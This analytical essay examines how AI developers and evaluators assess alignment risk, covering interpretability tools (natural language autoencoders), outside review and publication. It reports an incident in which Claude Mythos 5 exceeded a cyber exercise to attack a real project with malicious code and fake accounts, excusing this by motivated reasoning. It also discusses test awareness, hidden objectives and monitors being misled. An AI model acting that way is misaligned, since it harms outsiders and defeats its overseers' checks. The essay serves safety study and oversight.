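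The critic concluded that Anthropic's verdict of very low alignment risk was more confident than its methods allowed, but did not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. That seems fair, and the objection about the control is hard to answer without more data. The critic could make the case almost entirely from numbers that Anthropic had published, so a vaguer system card would have been harder to criticize.

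### Claude Mythos 5 before and after July 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, the verdict most people saw was about its behaviour. On the launch page, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, based on its automated alignment assessment. In the system card, it likewise placed the model roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. But it also reported there, from evidence about the model's internals, that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals and is aware that they are transgressive. Anthropic added that the model had significant awareness of being tested and graded, which it did not always put into words.

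In July, UK AISI was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. Mythos 5 went outside the challenge and attacked an unrelated, real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) said the incident caused no real-world harm but called it serious.

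UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across the models it tested. It found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

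Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who work at the institute, tried to find out why. Their method needed no access to the model's internals. A model can hold only so much text at once, so a long-running agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

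After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

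Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The errors always supported a conclusion that let it continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

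To see whether the incident was a freak, they built 100 simulated challenges and measured how far each of eight models would go.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
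| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic had described Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as similar in their level of misaligned behaviour, but in the institute's scenarios one attacked more than seven times as often as the other. These results are compatible, because the institute designed the scenarios after the incident to bring out this one kind of conduct, and Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before it could attack. But the launch page gave an average over many kinds of misbehaviour, which can be similar for two models that differ greatly in one of them. The awkward finding from the model's internals was a better guide than that average to what happened in July.

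### Two accounts of the same attack

Anthropic and the institute published their analyses of the incident on the same day in October. They had shared findings before then, and a small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. The institute was also passing the material to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

The two accounts agree on a good deal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, had already blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that earlier system cards had described both. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found a similar bias in a separate incident of its own, where Mythos 5 leaned towards believing that its targets were simulated. The institute's replays relied on the model's behaviour, answers and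 written reasoning, so someone who distrusts every tool for reading activations can still accept this part of the explanation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a report on a technology news site, describes a disagreement over whether the newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models, which attacked far less, did so much more often.

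Anthropic could test this by suppressing test awareness in Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and running the same 100 scenarios to see whether the attacks come back. If they came back more often than in a control using random directions, the improvement would look shallow. If they didn't, the case that better training explains the improvement would be stronger, though the suppression might have been incomplete. An outside team could run the same test only if Anthropic let it steer the models.

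Only Anthropic could make the June card's statement that Mythos 5 is aware of transgressing, too, and the statement seems inconsistent with the institute's findings. In July the model wrote that its targets were simulated. That looks like an excuse if its activations represented the attack as a transgression at the time, but if they didn't, the model may have reasoned its way to a mistake. The institute's interviews can't settle this because they show what the model says when asked, and even a person can correctly answer a question that never occurred to them while they were busy. The researchers found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. They also acknowledge that both their main sources, the model's reasoning and its answers, come from the model under investigation and are hard to verify.

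Interpretability could help fill this gap, but a reading of "transgression" would need careful handling. A cybersecurity exercise consists of breaking into things, so the concept of breaking rules might be active even while a model does what the exercise permits. To show that Mythos 5 knew it had gone beyond what was permitted, researchers would want the reading to be lower during the authorised steps and to rise when the model left the simulated network and attacked a third party. Outsiders with the transcript could identify those moments, but they would still need Anthropic to supply the activations.

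The incident also shows why one might want such readings despite their faults. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by a bad argument, just as the model was. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its own monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in the company's separate incident, because the reasoning made that conduct look acceptable. OpenAI's models pose a related difficulty. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it is hard to know what it would have done if it had believed them. The institute could not answer this question even with full access to the written reasoning of all the models it tested.

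### What changed the official verdict

Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk during 2026. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which involved attacks on real people and organisations. The June finding about transgression, published weeks earlier, had not changed the rating, and the model still launched with a reassuring verdict.

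Interpretability findings in system cards seem so far to have served mostly as commentary on verdicts that rest on other evidence. This is understandable, because everyone can agree on what an attack on a real software project means, whereas a reading of activations always leaves room for a harmless interpretation. A reader who dismisses the findings loses less than one might expect, at least when they are offered as reassurance.

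The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a different problem. As the LessWrong contributor cheema complained, it contains little detail on test awareness. If the newer models attack less because they recognise tests more often, this is the measurement readers most need.

Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that methods for turning a model's internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although the company already bases some of its monitors on them. A developer can reasonably use an unreliable detector as one more alarm, since a false alarm takes some time to investigate and a true one may be very valuable. But a public safety claim that would not hold without these methods relies on them more than the people who built them do.

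Anthropic supplies most of the material for this kind of criticism, but that is little evidence of whether its models are more dangerous than those of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. None of the objections above would apply to a developer that published no interpretability readings, but its readers would have no evidence from the model's internals in either direction. The absence of awkward findings in its system card would therefore not show that the model had no awkward properties.

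### Questions to put to such a passage

- Would the verdict change if someone deleted the passage? For Sonnet 4.5 the release would probably have gone ahead just the same. Where the answer is yes, the reading deserves much closer scrutiny.

- Which version of the model did the researchers examine? Some of the work on Sonnet 4.5 used an earlier snapshot, which was more sensitive to steering than the finished model. The version on sale is the one that matters to the public.

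- What is the percentage a percentage of? It might be episodes, conversation branches or a sample of tokens, and awareness of a grader is a much wider category than exploitation of one.

- What happened in the control? It should be possible to tell whether a random direction had the same effect, how many directions the team tried and whether the figure in the summary belongs to the best of them.

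- Could the reading look the same in an innocent case? A concept of rule-breaking may be active during an authorised exercise in breaking in, and a concept of testing may be active because the prompt mentions a test.

- Who judged the results? If it was another model from the same developer, one would like to know how often people or unrelated models agreed with it.

- Is there anything an outsider could observe that would count against the claim? The institute's replays could have shown Mythos 5 stopping as soon as it learned that the maintainer was real, and the finding of motivated reasoning is more credible because it survived that possibility.

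- Did the previous card report the same measurement, on the same tests? If the new one leaves it out, it is worth asking the developer why.

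## Publishing the method: what outsiders can then check, and reasons to withhold

Many of the doubts about readings in system cards would shrink if developers published their methods in full. Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for this kind of openness. Cotra works at METR, the independent evaluator, and her argument covers all the evidence on whether people might lose control of AI, of which interpretability is only a part. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but she thinks they should be able to read the report and form their own view on hard scientific questions rather than have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

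### The argument for publication

Cotra says little about the harm that publication might do. With a premise about harm added, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody has settled methods for measuring this kind of risk, so any conclusion depends on judgement calls.
2. Honest and competent people can get those calls wrong.
3. Other scientists are much more likely to find the mistakes if they can see the evidence and how the evaluator analysed it.
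4. Publishing does less harm than the mistakes would.
5. So evaluators and developers should publish as much of the evidence as they can.

She expects three benefits. Companies would learn how their competitors handle practical problems such as monitoring. They seldom share this privately, for social and legal reasons, and papers and system cards tend to leave out the details. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed than company staff do, could join the debate about safety standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

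Cotra admits that perfect transparency is unachievable because evaluators have limited staff and must work around redactions of companies' intellectual property. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra nonetheless thinks that a careful reader's interpretation of that report is about as good as her own. Her earlier *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) discusses a far more radical idea from the AI Futures Project, in which anyone could see nearly everything that any AI researcher can see, and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. Outsiders could then check any interpretation of any model, but the project proposed this as part of an arms control deal between the United States and China, and no company is likely to adopt it alone.

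Developers make most interpretability readings themselves and have a stake in the results, so their honesty is harder to take for granted than METR's. This strengthens the case for openness. But publication also achieves less, because outsiders can read the agents' words quoted in METR's report, while a single activation in even a small model is a list of several thousand numbers. Developers usually publish a tool's interpretation of those numbers, and readers can't judge the evidence as well as the author can until they know how good the tool is.

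Anthropic wants such readings to inform the public. Lindsey lists a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the reasons his team changed its priorities. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a good test of Cotra's argument because the company used it before publishing it, and outsiders have had about seven months to examine it.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

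Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Mythos Preview, released in April. On 7 May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a paper explaining how NLAs work, along with code and NLAs for open models.

Both halves of an NLA are language models made from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other half, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and has to produce the original numbers. Training tries to make the average error as small as possible:

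L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's reconstruction of h from that text. In each training step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations and the reconstructor rebuilds them from the descriptions. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of text that led to a close match, while the reconstructor is trained directly on its errors.

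Researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6–0.8, so their squared error was 20–40% of what that guess would leave.

Neither formula measures whether the verbalizer's text is true. If the verbalizer wrote "purple bicycle" whenever an activation encoded suspicion of a test, and the reconstructor learned to map that phrase back to the activation, the score could be just as high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or to relate to the activation's meaning. In some of their early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose.

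They dealt with this mainly by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. A penalty in the later training discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from this starting point. The text is readable largely because it began as an imitation of one model's guesses about another's thoughts. The paper acknowledges that the prompt for the guesses "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases.

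*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects on philosophical grounds that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. The name Little John, for example, identifies a man in the Robin Hood stories who is in fact enormous. The critics compare NLAs to chain of thought, which is also text that a model has learned to produce alongside a process and that people take as a report on that process. They think NLAs bring back the problem that NLAs were meant to solve.

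### How Anthropic tested it

If the training objective can't guarantee true descriptions, the evidence that they are true has to come from tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five kinds of task where they could predict what an activation should contain. The NLAs improved on these tasks during training, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The researchers concede that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tasks can't show that an NLA reads anything beyond the text.

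Some of their case studies are more persuasive. In one, early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. The descriptions had led them to something they could check directly in the training data, though nobody outside Anthropic could have done so.

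They also used the reconstructor to try to change what the model wrote. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet and the NLA's description indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, which is decent evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

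However, NLAs made false claims about the model's input text at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers also tested for a private code between the two halves by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their order. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the two halves seem to rely mostly on ordinary meaning.

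To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers took the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on a popular programming benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use.

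Counting awareness when it appears at any one of 50 tokens is a judgement call. Using 500 tokens could only have raised the rates or left them the same, and using five would have tended to lower them. The researchers call the rule arbitrary, warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and recommend using the figures only for comparisons. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA found awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the passage where it did so. A newspaper reader who saw only the 26% wouldn't know any of this, and Cotra's claim that such results depend on judgement calls seems plainly correct here.

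To check whether the measure followed the model's real suspicions, the researchers compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from test awareness. The measure generally moved in the expected direction, though several differences from rewriting were within the noise.

The last test was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score models during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor won if it discovered the motive behind the behaviour. Without access to the training data, it won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

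That is an improvement, but it gives little support to a claim that a model has no hidden motive. If an audit misses a hidden motive 85% of the time, a clean result is at most about 1.2 times as likely from a model without the motive as from a model with it (1 / 0.85). At least one of ten independent audits would find the motive about 80% of the time, but most of the ten reports would be wrong, and in a real audit nobody would know which ones. Anthropic also placed the NLA at a layer where earlier research had found signs of the motive, and someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. NLAs at a later layer never revealed the motive, though they did reveal individual biases.

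### What outsiders have found since May

Publication let outsiders criticize the method without much computing power. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a single AMD graphics chip to test the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The test measured whether the verbalizer's text helps a reader distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one, with the reconstructor standing in for the reader. The reconstructor turned each account back into an activation, and the account whose reconstruction was closer to the original activation was chosen as the true one.

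The true account scored better in all 320 comparisons with false accounts that described other conversations. Another model then copied the true account and changed one claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Against these copies, the true account scored better only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), where guessing would give 50%. The reconstruction error is the angle between the real and the rebuilt activation. Changing one claim increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while lightly rewording the account without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was far more sensitive to wording than to truth.

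The 60% is a rough figure because it comes from 35 conversations and one small model. Denamganaï also assumed that the verbalizer's original text was true. Since verbalizers invent details, some of the changed claims may have been false already, which would pull the score towards 50%. A different way of scoring might also give a better result. In a related task, a small probe trained on the reconstructor's output separated original from altered descriptions far better than the reconstructor's usual score did. Still, the finding agrees with Anthropic's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so they called the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims.

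Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA's training with implausible statements. After full training it scored 0.68 on reconstruction, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a model acting as judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. For the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning to 7.6% at the end. The experiment clearly shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't make the text true.

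Another worry is that the verbalizer may mostly be summarising the prompt. Anurin, whose work Denamganaï also cites, found that the reconstructor for one open model could make fairly good use of descriptions written for another. Summaries would produce this result, since a summary of a conversation is useful whichever model read it. But this isn't proof, because two models might represent the same text in similar ways.

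If Anurin is right, readings of test awareness are harder to interpret. A description such as "safety evaluation context" might mean that the model had recognised a test, or only that the verbalizer, which is built from the same model, classified the prompt as one. Two of Anthropic's three comparisons can't separate these possibilities, because a summary of the prompt would also change when the prompt became more realistic or came from a real user. Steering is more informative because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. But it shows that the NLA detects a concept of testing when researchers add one to the activations, and an ordinary prompt may not produce such a distinct signal.

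Some outside evidence favours NLAs. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the released NLAs for four open models from three families. They took versions of these models that had learned a secret word and how to conceal it. For each altered model, they subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's on the same prompt, and gave the difference to the verbalizer. The secret word appeared in the verbalizer's text for most of the altered models. The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's message, and the altered model didn't have to write anything, so a tool that only summarised conversations could not have found the word.

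Blasi Núñez and colleagues also found that an NLA usually still worked after the model it was made for was lightly retrained. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models, with 70 billion parameters. This is relevant to the closed models because Anthropic typically builds the NLAs for its most capable models from early snapshots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that transfer between versions seems good but that they didn't study it carefully.

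Other researchers have tried to improve the method. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes changing the model under study so that people can decode its activations more easily and check the explanations. It tests each claim in an explanation on artificial stories and marketplaces built from templates, where the true content of every activation is known. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Anwen Hao adapts the design to describe what happens between two layers instead of at one point. Someone also posted on the forum LessWrong an improved version of another Anthropic technique, a "lens" for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey built that improvement into the next version.

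So Cotra seems right that publication exposes mistakes and limits, but this may take a long time. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that much of the field, himself included, misread some of its best-known public evidence. For example, researchers took a neuron in an image model that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now attributes such cases mostly to ordinary problems with the design of early models and with the tools, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, a mistaken interpretation survived for years even though the evidence was public, but the public evidence also allowed him to revisit and challenge it.

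### Testing the instrument is not checking the reading

Outsiders have learned a good deal about how NLAs behave on Qwen, Gemma and Llama, but they can't repeat any reading of Mythos Preview. They are in much the same position as scientists who build a breathalyser from a published design. The scientists can test it on volunteers and measure how often it goes wrong, but they still won't know whether a particular driver was over the limit last week.

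Besides being built for different models, the open NLAs and the Claude ones were trained on different mixes of text. For the open NLAs, Anthropic drew half of the activations used in reinforcement learning from chat conversations. For the Claude ones, only about 5% of the text came from transcripts of assistants at work, and the rest resembled ordinary web text and books. An outsider who finds that the Qwen verbalizer mostly summarises its prompt therefore can't tell whether the Claude one does too. Anthropic could argue that its larger models make better verbalizers, and the Opus 4.6 NLA's best scores on four of the five tasks are some evidence for this. A critic could respond that Claude is also better at inventing plausible explanations.

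Releasing this method's tool would come close to releasing the model. The verbalizer starts as a complete copy of the model under study, so anyone who had the verbalizer for Claude would have a slightly retrained Claude. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers. A probe may be only one list of numbers, so releasing it would reveal much less of the model, but outsiders can't use it without the model's activations.

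Customers can at least send prompts to a closed model that is on sale, which sometimes lets them check the behaviour that a reading is supposed to explain. One of the paper's experiments appears to be an exception. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, and the NLA's descriptions indicated that the model knew about the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the result depends on fine details of how the model runs and appears impossible to replicate through the public service. Publishing this limitation was still useful, because an outsider who failed to replicate the result might otherwise have suspected something worse.

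Publishing the method can make a clean report somewhat stronger evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the developer uses the probe that catches 95% of hidden objectives, and a reader thinks there is a 95% chance that the developer's work is sound and a 95% chance that the developer is candid. A clean report is then about 7 times as likely if there is no hidden objective as if there is one. If the developer publishes its method and outsiders find no fault with it, the reader might raise the chance of sound work to 99%, which increases the ratio to about 9. For someone who had watched the measurement, the ratio would be 19.8. Most of the difference between 9 and 19.8 comes from doubt about candour.

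Publishing a method can also lower readers' confidence in it, and sometimes it should. After Denamganaï's test, it would be unwise to rely heavily on one surprising phrase from a verbalizer, whichever company made it. The same caution is useful for every past and future reading of this kind, including those from models that outsiders will never be able to access.

### Reasons to withhold

Developers worry, with some reason, that publication will help their competitors, because tools that find faults in a model help people build better models. A rival could use an NLA for quality control, as when one traced the Russian answers to bad training data. But keeping NLAs secret would probably not have gained Anthropic much time. Chalnev arrived at a very similar design at about the same time, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently written a proposal for something like it in 2023.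 Training an NLA for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, which is well within a rival's means.

Cotra wants companies to copy each other's safety work, so she would count some help to competitors as a benefit. The commercial objection is stronger when a reading would reveal details of a model's design or training data. Even a published probe's length reveals how many numbers the model uses for each activation. These are reasons to remove the details, but they don't justify hiding how the researchers made the measurement or how often it fails.

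Another reason to withhold details is that an attacker who knows exactly what a monitor looks for can try to get past it. Attackers using a closed model can't see its activations, so they can't watch the monitor's score change, but they could practise on an open model. Zhang and colleagues replayed Gemini's runs through a different model and still detected false claims, which suggests that some signals carry over between models. Some ways of evading a monitor may carry over too. It seems reasonable for a developer to keep secret the exact probe and threshold it uses to block misuse, as banks do with their rules for detecting fraud. The general method is much less useful to an attacker, and its error rates are less useful still, so a system card should be able to include both.

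The most serious reason to withhold a method is that a monitor can lose its value if a model learns to satisfy it. If developers reward a model for readings that look harmless, the model may stop having bad intentions, or it may learn to represent them in a form the verbalizer doesn't detect. Both outcomes would earn the reward and produce readings that look the same.

This is a strong argument against training on the readings, but a weaker one against publishing the method. Only someone who trains the model can reward it in this way, and the developer already has the tool. Secrecy might even make matters worse, since outsiders who don't know a monitor exists can't ask whether the developer used it in training.

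However, models also learn from what people write about them. In the auditing game, Haiku 3.5 learned about the supposed biases from documents, before any training in how to exploit them. Anthropic chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI auditor because it didn't know the published paper about the game. A test can become less useful once it is public, and a future model that has read about its monitors may be harder to examine. This justifies withholding particular test prompts while they are in use. It is less clear that a model could make much use of a general description of NLAs, and researchers could study that question on open models.

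Privacy is a fairly good reason to withhold some evidence. Anthropic's comparison between tests and ordinary use relied on real users' conversations. The users had agreed to let the company train on these conversations, but presumably not to have them published. NLAs can also infer a user's gender or occupation from context, so publishing only their descriptions could still reveal personal details. A developer could repeat the comparison on public conversations and publish that version. Denamganaï used WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI models.

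Writing up a method also takes time that researchers would rather spend on the next experiment. But they don't have to publish a finished paper. Anthropic introduces its *Circuits Updates* by asking readers to treat the results like remarks from a colleague at a lab meeting. An informal note with the right numbers would answer many questions that a polished system card leaves open.

### Releasing part of the evidence

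A developer with a good reason to keep one thing secret can usually publish the rest.

| What the developer does | What outsiders can check | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method but holds back the test prompts | Whether the technique works on prompts of their own | Whether the developer's prompts were a fair test |
| Publishes the method and prompts but holds back the trained probe or verbalizer | Whether a tool made in the same way works on an open model | How well the developer's own tool works, and at what threshold |
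| Publishes after a delay | Everything in the release, once it arrives | The claim itself, while people are acting on it |
| Releases trained tools for open models only | Error rates, typical mistakes and proposed improvements | Whether these carry over to the closed model, and every reading of that model |

Anthropic released NLAs on open models after a delay of a month for Mythos Preview and roughly three months for Opus 4.6. Outside criticism took longer, and Denamganaï's test is dated 22 October. A delay does little harm if a reading only supplements the card, but if a release decision depends on the reading, the model may have been replaced before anyone outside finds the flaw. A developer in that position could publish the method before needing it, when there is no particular result to defend.

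A developer need not withhold its prompts permanently. It could publish a random half and keep the rest for future models, or publish each set after retiring it. If a tool performs much better on the secret prompts than on the public ones, readers should ask why. Outsiders lose less when a developer withholds a trained probe than when it withholds the probe's results, as long as the developer states the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the model version on which it measured them.

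The developer could also run its verbalizer on a set of public conversations and publish all the output instead of selected excerpts, which would reveal little about the model's weights. Outsiders could then count the false claims about each conversation and see how often the output mentions "evaluation" in innocent ones. They could also ask an ordinary language model to summarise the same conversations. If the summaries contained everything in the verbalizer's output, that would be evidence about the closed model's own verbalizer, and a good reason to doubt that it was reading the model's private thoughts.

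## Confidential review by outside evaluators

Outsiders can learn little from a published method about whether the developer would have reported a bad result. An evaluator who can read the unpublished runs, question the staff and publish a verdict is better placed to find out. Most of the public record of such reviews comes from METR, which has examined Anthropic's risk reports several times since 2025 and four companies together. It has found errors that readers could not have found from the public documents. But when a company's case drew on interpretability, METR worked from the company's own account of the readings.

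### The pilot review

The earliest of these is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low. Over about two months, it read the full report, a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, samples of data from the alignment assessment, and internal evidence about dangerous capabilities.

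Anthropic removed some details from the public version about how it filters training data and trains its models, and how one model differs from the next. It marked each gap in the text, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate. METR also considered whether the missing passages affected its own conclusions, and only those comparing the models did. For example, one gave an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR couldn't directly verify that estimate, but it thought Anthropic was right to withhold it.

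METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception in its chain of thought, because a model trained that way might only learn to stop writing about it. Anthropic first replied that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer looks like an honest mistake, since Anthropic itself found the evidence against it. But it might have gone uncorrected if nobody outside the company had been able to ask.

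Preparing evidence for an outside evaluator sometimes reveals what an internal review missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

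To check for misrepresentation in the pilot review, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic openly called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence that the company was candid, and METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

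METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could have learned to recognise tests, or to pursue misaligned goals in simple ways, without reasoning about them in writing. Interpretability might help investigate this possibility, which cast doubt on the alignment assessment that Anthropic relied on heavily. METR recommended testing whether the model could tell evaluations from real use, possibly after fine-tuning it to be good at this. METR could in principle have run this behavioural test without access to activations.

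METR also objected to Anthropic's citing successes in auditing games as support for its audits. It replied that the behaviours planted in the models were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that the same auditors would catch something rare or sophisticated. This objection applies equally to audits with or without interpretability tools.

### A search that found nothing

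By March 2026, METR was reviewing Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, which included two claims about an alignment assessment that drew partly on interpretability investigations. The first was that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The second was that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from this kind of assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees with the first claim but marks the second "uncertain" and notes significant problems with the reasoning.

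METR, an outside evaluator, agreed only that Anthropic had looked for hidden goals in Opus 4.6 and found none. A journalist could have accurately reported that an independent evaluator agreed with a finding based partly on interpretability, but many readers would have taken this to mean that the model had no hidden goals.

METR was uncertain for two main reasons. It expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The alignment assessment had also missed some examples of clearly misaligned behaviour, though of low severity, and METR thought there might be others, some of them worse.

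The review lists the evidence METR used: Anthropic's documents and answers, outside research, METR's measurement of the length of tasks the model can complete, and early results from some unreleased evaluations. METR itself therefore measured only behaviour. It based its agreement about the interpretability investigations on Anthropic's report of them and did not repeat any.

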